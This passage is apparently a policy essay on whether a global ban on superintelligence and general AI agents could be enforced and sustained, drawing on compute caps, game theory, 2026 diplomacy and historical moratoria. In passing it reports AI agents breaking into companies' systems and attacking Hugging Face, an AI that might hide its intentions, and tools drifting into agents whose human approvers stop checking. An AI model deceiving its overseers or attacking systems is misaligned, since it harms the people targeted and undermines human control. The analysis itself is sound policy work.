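A steady threefold improvement each year would at least give governments some warning, but progress can also come in jumps, as it did with the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Scher and colleagues cite the 2024 study for the claim that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the threefold rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) attribute a factor of 60 to the same study, and their own estimate is about 77 for the amounts of computation used in 2017. A sixtyfold cut would equal nearly four years of progress.

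Some improvements need little computation. In post-training, developers adjust an existing model, for instance by rewarding it for correct reasoning. Estimates collected by Epoch AI usually put the gain from a single post-training innovation at 5 to 30 times. MIRI's draft treaty therefore sets a stricter limit, 10²³ FLOP, on further training of models that predate it. Sixteen unmonitored chips could reach that limit in about five months.

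Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it run for longer, which doesn't add to its training compute. A different approach to AI might need far less computation than today's neural networks. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. If someone found one, a cap on FLOP might offer almost no protection.

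### Would a cap slow the progress that weakens it?

Gundlach and colleagues give the best reason to think progress would be slower under a fixed limit. They removed recent improvements from small models one at a time and found that most saved less than half the computation. Together, the improvements gave less than a tenfold gain. They estimate that most of the progress up to 2023 came from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Both save more as training runs get larger. Epoch AI reports that in their experiments the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

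If most progress is like this, much of what looks like a stream of new ideas is the growing benefit of a few old ones, and a cap would stop that growth. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* goes further and argues that most of the ideas would never have appeared if computation had stayed expensive, because researchers find them by trial and error.

But Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸. Epoch AI also suspects that much of the recent progress came from better training data, which a cap would not directly prevent. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would not have kept researchers from noticing the transformer's advantage either, since it was already visible in runs many millions of times smaller. As long as research stayed legal, companies would have a new reason to look for efficient methods, because they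 could no longer compete by training larger models.

Automated research could speed up technical progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that AI may take over work on algorithms relatively early, because that work is mostly ordinary research and engineering. Agents like Anthropic's automated alignment researchers could presumably search for more efficient training methods too. Historical rates probably overstate how fast progress would be under a cap, unless research agents were unrestricted, in which case they probably understate it.

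### Lowering the limit

Officials could lower the cap as methods improve. They could decide how quickly to lower it by testing new models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which MIRI's treaty would already let them inspect.

To offset threefold annual progress for ten years, governments would have to divide the cap by about 59,000, to 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 can perform that much computation in under ten hours. The cap would be less than a tenth of the estimated computation used to train AlphaFold, so a rule meant to stop superintelligence would also restrict ordinary scientific work. Exemptions could protect some of that work, but officials would have to examine thousands of small projects to decide which ones deserved them.

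The chip limit would have to fall too. At the same rate, a limit of 16 chips would fall to one in two and a half years. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100. If the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

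Lowering the limit could therefore work for a few years, if governments were willing to keep tightening it. Over several decades, though, the rule would expand from covering a handful of companies to covering everyone with a computer.

### Restricting research

MIRI's draft is meant to slow the progress itself. It would restrict research that makes general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered computers, and work on better AI chips. Officials would classify each topic as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could work on controlled topics under supervision, but nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

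Even if the restrictions only partly succeeded, cutting the rate from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, the hundredfold fall would take 25 years instead of four. That delay is the strongest argument for the restrictions, which Scher and colleagues themselves call controversial and "normally a bad idea".

The measure would restrict scientific freedom considerably. Its proponents cite a precedent in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. It is still unsettled whether this is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a publication over a planned article explaining the hydrogen bomb. AI research would be harder to contain than bomb design was in 1946. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, millions have at least basic technical knowledge, and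 much of what they know is already public.

Enforcement would also be weakest where a surprise could do the most damage. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a secret project with hundreds of researchers and thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers might escape attention. Research restrictions would therefore be better at slowing steady progress than at preventing a rare breakthrough.

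### Controlling models that already exist

Lowering the cap or banning research would not affect models that already exist, so governments would also have to control who runs the dangerous ones and for what purpose.

With 2025 methods, training required much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so inspectors could require monitored data centres to use slow cables that allowed people to use existing models but not to train large new ones. It is much harder to tell whether a permitted model is doing something forbidden, such as designing its successor. Inspectors would need to know what users asked the model and what it did for them, and both might be private or commercially secret. Some AI companies already watch for attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how comprehensive that monitoring is.

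Outside those data centres, control may be impossible. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. They had published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for many of these, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with about a trillion parameters at one byte each, so the 16-chip rule would let people run very large models unobserved.

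Scher and colleagues wrote their draft to control training because existing models, as of August 2025, did not obviously seem able to help much in building a superintelligence. That judgement looks dated now that agents conduct research for days and have broken into other companies' systems. A treaty adopted today would probably need, from the start, rules on running the strongest models, and those rules would become less effective with each further year that developers publish model weights.

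### Overhang

If a ban did hold, ending it could release an overhang of hardware and methods that people had been unable to use fully.

If the 10²⁴ FLOP cap lasted ten years while companies kept building data centres to run permitted models, a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the limit within six hours of the cap ending. It could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight months. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. At that pace, the thousandfold increase from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than four years.

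Ten years of better methods would add to the jump, but by less than the 59,000-fold gain that threefold annual progress implies, because developers would already have used most of those methods in the small models the limit allowed. The surprise would come from methods whose benefits grow with scale. A method that helped only modestly at 10²⁴ FLOP might help far more at 10²⁷, and the limit would have kept anyone from testing it at that scale.

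Critics think this makes a pause more dangerous than steady development. When models improve gradually, people can find a fault in one generation and correct it before the next. A sudden jump after a pause could skip the generations whose failures would have been serious but survivable, and take developers straight to a system that nobody could control. Rival companies would probably all restart at the same time.

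This is a good objection to a ban that simply ends on a fixed date, but a weaker argument for never pausing. Without the ban, developers would probably have reached the same capabilities years earlier, with less alignment research behind them. The mistake would be to give up all control when the ban ends.

Governments could avoid much of the jump by raising the cap gradually. If they tripled it each year while methods also improved threefold, the combined increase would be ninefold a year. Computation and methods together have recently grown about fifteenfold a year, so development after the ban would be slower than it is now. But the chips for a much larger run would already exist, and any government or company that controlled enough of them could skip the remaining steps. Raising the cap gradually would also not help if the ban collapsed.

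Limits on chip production would help in both cases by restricting the hardware available for training. MIRI's draft would let its Executive Council restrict annual production to replacements and a modest expansion. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a tight enough limit would shrink the world's stock fairly soon. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled the existing chips and the industry that makes them, one of those countries might take a decade or more to regain the ability to build a superintelligence. They decided against this because the same chips run useful AI services. Even a milder limit would make those services scarcer and more expensive, including the medical and scientific tools that are supposed to make a tool-only world worthwhile.

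## Would governments and companies keep to a ban for decades?

A ban with well-designed technical limits can still fail, because governments can repeal it or stop enforcing it, and companies can find ways around it. Governments could plausibly keep a ban for ten or twenty years if they were frightened enough of losing control of AI, but they seem much less likely to keep one for a century. None of the commitments that governments and companies made in 2026 comes close to a ban.

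### The survival calculation

Suppose a ban has a 2% chance of failing each year, whether through repeal, the collapse of a treaty or a secret project that succeeds. Its chance of lasting n years is then 0.98ⁿ. The table compares the chances of lasting at this and other invented rates.

| Yearly chance of failure | Lasts 20 years | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 78% | 61% |
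| 2% | 67% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 36% | 8% | Under 1% |
| 5% at first, falling by a tenth each year | 64% | 60% | 60% |

If the risk of failure stays at 2% a year, a ban meant to last 20 years has a two-in-three chance of lasting that long. If it failed in year 15, alignment researchers would still have had 15 extra years. A permanent ban with the same yearly risk would almost certainly fail eventually, after 50 years on average. That might be long enough for someone who wants the ban only until alignment is solved, but someone who thinks superintelligence could never be controlled, or would always be wrong, would see it as only postponing the disaster. To have even a 50% chance of lasting 500 years, a ban would need a yearly risk below about 0.14%.

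A permanent ban might succeed if the risk keeps falling. In that case, shown in the last row of the table, a ban that gets through its first 20 years has a 94% chance of never failing. The risk might fall this way once companies found other things to sell, engineers moved to other work and inspections became routine. It could also rise, since better methods would bring forbidden systems within reach of smaller groups.

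### Why tools tend to become agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools are unstable because agents will outcompete them, partly on speed. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the process. The better the program gets, the more a firm gains by removing the person.

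Gwern's example from chess shows how far this can go. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human errors, including mouse slips, decided more and more games.

Gwern also argues that agents learn better, because they can choose what to study, how long to work on a problem and what to try next. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, then became superhuman by playing against itself. But this is a weaker argument against a tool-only regime, because AlphaGo was still a narrow system, and a regime that forbade only general agents would allow it.

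*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to two MIRI researchers' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because users want it. It also claims that wanting docile tools isn't enough to get them, since training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. If so, a company could gradually turn a tool into an agent without intending to.

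The category of permitted tools can grow much broader without anyone repealing the rule, through a series of extensions that would not individually look like the end of the ban. Suppose a tool may work for one minute before a person has to approve what it does next, and companies persuade the regulator to increase that limit by half each year. After ten years the tool can work alone for nearly an hour, and after 20 years for more than two days.

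A fixed time limit would prevent this, but it wouldn't make people read what they approve. Gwern describes the US Air Force struggling to keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, with signs that the workload was leading those it had to approve decisions without really checking them.

Gwern concedes that law and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". The argument is therefore a reason to expect that the yearly risk of a ban failing would never fall to zero, though it doesn't show that every ban must fail.

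### When would a country rather pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to show that whether a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, depends on how bad a loss of control would be. Critics of a moratorium often assume that racing is better in either case.

Roussel and colleagues model two countries that each decide whether to race or pause. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both get −C. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, and one that paused has none. The 15% is based on surveys of AI researchers, which vary widely.

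Suppose the countries are equally capable and the winner takes everything (W = 1). If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. In the version where capability mostly decides the winner, a country that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to 82%. Racing is then worth 0.57 if C is 1, so the country races, but only 0.45 if C is 2, so it pauses.

More generally, a country prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

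C ≥ W(1 − e⁻ᴮ)(1 − p) / 0.15 − 1,

where p is its chance of winning when both make the same choice, and B measures how much racing speeds it up (1.5 in this example). For equal rivals the threshold is about 1.6.

That holds only while the rival pauses too. If the rival is racing, pausing is the better reply only when C is above about 8.9. Between 1.6 and 8.9, both countries would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each will race if it expects the other to. Diplomacy and inspections could lead both to pause in that range. Below 1.6, these measures would be little use, because each country would want to cheat even if it knew the other was keeping its word.

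A big lead changes the result. Suppose one country would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses to avoid a catastrophe, and the other country races because it sees a chance to overtake. If C is above 3.6, both countries pause.

Pausing is more attractive when winning would bring a smaller advantage, or when people doubt that anyone can build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium are limited but may be closer than people assume, because experts and the public have become more worried since 2023.

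Their preprint, whose co-authors include Aguirre and another member of the Future of Life Institute, is useful evidence against the claim that racing is always rational, but much weaker evidence that a ban would last. In its model, two countries choose once, whereas real governments could change their minds every year. The model also has no inspections, and its authors expect that adding more countries would make a pause harder to sustain.

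In this model, one country also still wins the race to superintelligence when both pause, and it does so without any risk. The results therefore apply to a temporary pause that completely solves the safety problem, but not to a permanent ban under which nobody wins.

### Deterrence without trust

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how countries might restrain each other without a treaty. If one made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks on its training runs or, in extreme cases, strikes on its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argues that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. It also argues that governments are in a race that voluntary industry pauses "cannot change".

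The threat of sabotage could support a ban, since a country that cheated might lose its data centres before it gained anything. But rivals can only sabotage a project they know about, and better methods would make projects smaller and easier to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues also want countries to compete by adopting AI widely, including in weapons. Such deterrence might hold back superintelligence, but it would leave general agents in use.

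Relying on threats to keep a ban for 50 years could also go wrong. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that avoiding nuclear disaster has taken statecraft, luck and sometimes "the narrowest of margins". Countries that enforced an AI ban this way would need similar luck.

### Elections and fading memory

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that required AI developers to share safety test results with the government. Roussel and colleagues count the order as a sign of growing concern. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

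In 50 years the United States holds at least 12 presidential elections. If each had a 10% chance of producing a president who ended the ban, the ban would have a 28% chance of surviving all 12. A ban that one party passed against the other's opposition would probably be less likely to last. Signers of the Statement on Superintelligence range from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, which is some reason to hope that both parties could support a ban.

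Political support can also appear very quickly, and it may fade just as quickly once news coverage shifts to other subjects. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned, warning of human extinction. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, reports that within three days more than 70 British parliamentarians had publicly called for a ban.

A successful ban would make public support harder to sustain by preventing the incidents that remind people why they wanted it. Someone who was 20 when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face will be 70 in 2076, and most voters by then will have no memory of the attack. The benefits of general agents may seem much more real to them than the danger.

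### What companies and governments did in 2026

In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Game theory predicts this from close rivals who don't trust each other. The change suggests that even a company founded on worries about AI safety will not keep a promise alone when doing so would put it at a disadvantage.

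Some company leaders say they would slow down if others did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the World Economic Forum in January that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same, according to Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

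Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, seems more worried. He wrote in November that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press described it as the companies' promise to police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Outside evaluators and auditors could be useful under a ban, but the accord does not forbid general agents or superintelligence.

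The British government refused to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence on the day he introduced it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach", though it left open narrower measures on national security.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to separate statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims for the November round, which included sharing ways to test advanced models and keeping human judgement in control, but not limiting development.

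Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

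The agreement is a small-scale tool-only rule, since it lets AI advise but leaves decisions to people. It already faces the pressure Gwern describes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He thinks without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations. The US secretary of war announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command less than two months before the Shenzhen meeting.

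Neither the United States nor China has agreed to stop competing. Three days before Trump and Xi met, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the Americans persisted, CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実* reports.

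Trump said afterwards that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", but that he would oppose any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he also said "whoever wins SI wins". In the game-theory model, this means he believes W is close to 1, which makes racing more attractive. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, but a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* had predicted in May that Beijing would pursue stricter rules and faster deployment of agents at the same time.

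### Bans that have lasted

Philip Hunt, a Labour peer who wants a moratorium on superintelligence, replies that countries have agreed to limit dangerous technologies before, even when relations were bad. He points out that 98% of nations have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997.

Hunt's other examples are less reassuring. He mentions a landmark nuclear treaty of the 1980s, presumably the one on intermediate-range missiles, which the United States left in 2019. He also praises the Ottawa Treaty against landmines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left that treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they felt threatened. Most members have stayed, but those that left had the strongest reason to want landmines.

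A treaty can also survive while a member breaks it. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly ran a huge bioweapons programme for more than 15 years. The convention is still in force, and the violation didn't cause a global catastrophe. If a secret project built an uncontrollable superintelligence, the world might not be able to recover.

One long-lived treaty is weak evidence about the yearly risk that a ban will fail. A ban with a nearly 10% chance of failing each year would still have about a 5% chance of lasting 30 years. Several successful bans would be better evidence, but people who want a new ban tend to cite the ones that worked. Chemical weapons were also easier to give up than general agents would be, because they never had a large civilian market.

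Browne's case for optimism is that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. That is probably true, but a government might believe its own engineers could control the technology. According to RUSI's article, some scientists on the Manhattan Project feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and the test went ahead. A government afraid of losing an AI race might accept a much less reliable calculation.

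### Would slowing down be enough?

If a ban is hard to keep, governments might prefer to slow development instead. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, thinks slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat" and that only a worldwide prohibition can prevent extinction.

He is right that reaching an uncontrollable superintelligence in 2040 would be no better than reaching it in 2030, apart from the extra ten years. But people might use those years to make it controllable. In the earlier example where the risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, a ten-year delay cut it to 7%. ControlAI's own 20-year plan, *A Narrow Path*, relies on the same idea.

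A better argument for prohibition is that a clear line is easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a company has trained a forbidden system, but can't easily judge whether it is developing AI slowly enough. Companies that slow down voluntarily can also speed up again whenever a rival gets close.

Miotti would rely on a coalition of strong countries, backed by deterrence and the West's control over advanced chips. That control may not last for decades. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". Once China could make enough advanced chips, the coalition would need its consent or have to rely on threats.

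## Could a temporary ban become permanent by default?

Bans can also fail by staying in force after the reasons for them have gone. Some scientific and environmental moratoria have lasted this way, mostly where people had moral objections to the activity. A ban on general agents would face much richer opponents, so in its early years it would be more likely to collapse than to become permanent. If it lasted for decades, many of those opponents would have turned to other things, and it could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

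### Barnett's estimate

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) divides moratoria on technology into those that were soon lifted and those that became indefinite bans. He puts the pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research in the first group, and the bans on human cloning and above-ground nuclear tests in the second. The nuclear example doesn't quite fit, because the 1958 test moratorium collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the 1963 treaty was a new agreement.

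Barnett thought there was a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose an indefinite ban on advanced AI, by which he meant AI that could do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour. He defined an indefinite ban as legal restrictions that would delay the spread of this AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end date.

This covers much more than permanent bans. A ban that governments lifted after 11 years could count, and so would MIRI's treaty if it worked as intended. The estimate also doesn't assume that a pause has begun, so the risk for a ban already in force could be well above it. For example, if there were a 40% chance of some kind of pause and a 20% chance of a pause that became indefinite, a pause that had already begun would have a 50% chance of becoming indefinite.

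Barnett describes three ways governments could reach an indefinite ban. First, they could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. Second, they could keep extending a short pause. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that led to the closure of all its nuclear plants (although an earlier government had already passed a law to phase them out). Third, they could leave AI legal but regulate it so strictly that nobody builds it. Barnett thinks strict regulation is part of the reason American nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990.

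He expects governments to extend an AI pause by default, because an AI system might hide its intentions and developers could not prove it was safe. He doubts they could prove this within decades, or perhaps even centuries. Governments would also become more reluctant to end the pause the longer it lasted, because of the overhang. People with other motives, such as protecting jobs, could join the campaign to keep it.

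The argument about proof applies only if governments demand proof of safety rather than an acceptable level of risk. One commenter thought a pause of several decades would be worthwhile even if it gave people only a 20% chance of becoming 80% sure that AI was safe. Another, David Manheim, wanted permanent strict limits on any system that developers could not rigorously show to be safe, which is part of what worries Barnett.

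### Six cases

| Restriction | Started | Stated purpose | Stated exit | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | 1974 | Assess the hazards | An international conference | Scientists lifted it in 1975, with guidelines |
| US funding for gain-of-function research | 2014 | Weigh risks and benefits after laboratory accidents | A new federal policy | The government lifted it in 2017 and ordered a new pause in 2025 |
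| Commercial whaling | Adopted 1982 | Protect whale stocks | An assessment by 1990, then possible new catch limits | Still in force, though Norway and Japan hunt commercially |
| Human reproductive cloning | 1997 | Prevent unsafe births and allow time for debate | US advisers proposed a review after three to five years | Dozens of countries banned it with no end date |
| Heritable genome editing | 1990s in Europe, 2015 in the US | Safety and moral concerns | The US rule lapses unless Congress renews it each year | Congress has repeatedly renewed it |
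| Growing human embryos beyond 14 days | Proposed 1979, UK law 1990 | Allow some research within a moral limit | None | Still a common legal limit, but under pressure |

The moratorium on recombinant DNA was narrow. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues asked scientists to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new types of antibiotic resistance, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can exchange.

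The Asilomar conference met seven months later, and one of its main tasks was to decide whether to lift the moratorium. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then issued in 1976, which required stricter precautions for more hazardous experiments. Some experiments required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could amend the rules as researchers gained experience, and within a few years that experience showed the dangers were minimal.

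The gain-of-function pause stopped federal funding for certain experiments that could make viruses such as influenza and SARS more dangerous. Chemistry World's *US biomedical agency lifts three-year-old funding freeze on ‘gain-of-function’ studies* reports that the pause followed safety incidents at federal laboratories. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended it after 38 months, on the day the government released that policy.

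The US government lifted its pause on gain-of-function research without anyone having to show that the experiments had become safer. Some experts in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* thought the new policy still left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly. The pause in the American AI bill can end in a similar way, so this case suggests that it too could take years to end and leave the safety questions unanswered.

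Whaling is the most worrying precedent for anyone who wants a temporary ban on AI, because the whaling ban stayed in place even after scientists agreed on how to hunt safely. When the International Whaling Commission adopted the ban, it promised to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 and consider new catch limits. Its scientists developed a cautious method for setting those limits, which the Commission accepted in 1994. But members also wanted an inspection system before any hunting resumed, and they never agreed on one. By 1994, many members also opposed killing whales however healthy the stocks were. New limits need a three-quarters majority, so if 88 members vote, 23 can keep the ban.

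No conference like Asilomar had a mandate to decide when to go ahead with cloning or genome editing. Australia did review its cloning law in 2005, and afterwards allowed researchers to clone embryos for experiments but kept the ban on cloned babies. Safety has also improved slowly. In 2018, Chinese researchers announced the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep. They had transferred 79 embryos to get two surviving animals.

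For decades the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab barely restricted researchers, because they could not keep embryos alive that long. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days, and the limit became a practical constraint. The main international society for stem-cell research dropped its flat prohibition in 2021, and Britain's fertility regulator proposed a 28-day limit in 2024. So people may challenge even an old moral limit once it blocks work they are able to do.

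### What the bans that ended had in common

The two bans that ended were mainly about laboratory safety, and both had a process for deciding what came next. The four that lasted were about morality, either from the start or later on.

It helps if some body has the power to lift a ban, but the whaling commission had that power and could not use it. Visible progress on safety helped end the restrictions on recombinant DNA but was not necessary to end those on gain-of-function research. The effect of financial interests is harder to judge. Stanford University applied for a patent on gene splicing during the 1974 moratorium, and the biotechnology company Genentech was founded in 1976, so some people already had a financial reason to continue the research. Whalers also had a financial reason to continue, but their industry was small and shrinking, and hardly any companies were waiting to sell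 human reproductive cloning when it was banned.

AI has features of both groups. MIRI's case for a ban is about safety, and its draft treaty has a council that can change the limits. The companies that would profit from lifting the ban are also far larger than any in the table. But some supporters of a ban object to superintelligence on moral grounds. Even if the safety problem were solved, they might have enough votes to block a change that required a large majority.

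Six cases cannot establish much. Even if they were a random sample, four lasting bans out of six would be consistent with a true rate between about 22% and 96%. People also chose these cases because they are well known, and bans that ended quietly are easy to forget. Five of the six concern biology. With so few cases and four possible explanations, it is easy to find a pattern that would not hold for the next case.

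### How a ban becomes entrenched

A ban creates jobs for the people who enforce it. The American bill would set up a government department, and MIRI's treaty would need inspectors and people to track chips. These officials would also supply much of the evidence for any review of the ban. They could be honest and still lean towards keeping it, because they would see attempted violations in their work but not the medicines that general agents might have helped to discover.

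Some companies would come to depend on the ban too. For example, a company selling a tool that drafts contracts for lawyers to check would lose many customers if a general agent could handle the whole case. Today the richest AI companies want to sell general agents, but after 20 years under a ban, the richest ones might sell only tools and want general agents to stay illegal.

Stigma would reduce the evidence in favour of lifting the ban. A scientist who asked to study a banned system could lose funding or their colleagues' respect, as someone who proposed cloning a child would today. Young researchers would avoid the subject, and a council reviewing the ban would hear mostly from people who had never wanted to end it.

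The skills needed to judge safety could also disappear. In the 2000s the United States struggled to remake a material code-named Fogbank, which it had produced for its nuclear warheads in the 1980s. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. Something similar could happen with frontier AI. If 5% of the 5,000 researchers now at the leading companies left the field each year and nobody replaced them, only about 1,100 would remain after 30 years. Officials with too few experts to check the evidence would probably leave the ban in place.

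The combined effect could be large. Suppose a ban is no longer needed and governments have a 10% chance of lifting it each year. If that chance stays constant, they will almost certainly lift the ban eventually, after ten years on average. But if entrenchment reduces the chance by a tenth every year, to 9% in the second year and 8.1% in the third, there is about a 36% chance that they will never lift it. Supporters of a permanent ban would welcome entrenchment, because it also makes a ban less likely to fail.

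Governments could make a ban less entrenched by assigning reviews to a body that does not enforce it. They could also pay a small team to make the best case for lifting the ban at every review, much as OpenAI requires a dissenting report on its safety cases. Continued research on existing models would preserve many of the necessary skills. These measures would not remove the moral objections, nor should governments try to, but they would make it harder for a ban to continue only because nobody was able to question it.

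### Surveillance that outlives its purpose

Barnett's most serious objection is that a long ban would need a world government with intrusive powers. Countries have failed to get rid of tax havens, and a country that broke an AI ban would have much more to gain than a tax haven does. He thinks such a country might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

Enforcement would also get harder as computing became cheaper. Based on an estimate of how much computation the human brain does, Barnett suggests that about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also MIRI's cap, should eventually be enough to train human-level AI. That much computation cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two to three years, so even if a ban made hardware ten times as expensive, prices could return to their earlier level within about a decade. Governments would then have to monitor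 ordinary computers, as well as the exchange of ideas about better methods.

Barnett concludes that keeping a ban for more than a few decades would plausibly take "a global police state". To illustrate, he quotes a scenario by Nick Bostrom in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time, and if it detects suspicious activity, an officer at a monitoring station reviews the feed. Barnett would rather require AI companies to carry liability insurance and get licences for powerful systems.

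One commenter on the post pointed out that a tenfold rise in hardware prices would discourage the investment that makes hardware cheaper. The commenter also guessed that if AI had hardly changed by 2230, the reason would be strong social norms and controls on specialised hardware rather than constant surveillance of everyone. Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, thought governments would almost certainly end a pause before they accepted totalitarianism. Barnett replied that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, so he didn't see why a totalitarian world government was extremely unlikely.

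Stein-Perlman's point matters because, if people refused to let inspectors into their homes, the ban would collapse instead of producing a police state. But governments tend to add powers gradually, and each addition might look small compared with the risk of extinction.

Barnett also worries that a culture of distrust would remain after the ban ended. His evidence is that East Germans are still more likely than West Germans to vote for socialist politicians, decades after reunification. This shows that a regime can influence political views long after it ends, but voting for a socialist party is very different from accepting surveillance. East Germans occupied the secret police's offices within months of the Berlin Wall's fall.

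Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of MIRI's treaty, including the centralising of AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers, but argue that continuing as now creates a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. A private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the system obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, and it might never be possible to remove them.

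They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts what people may publish about nuclear weapons. They would limit the new powers by defining them narrowly, sharing control among several countries and making their use transparent.

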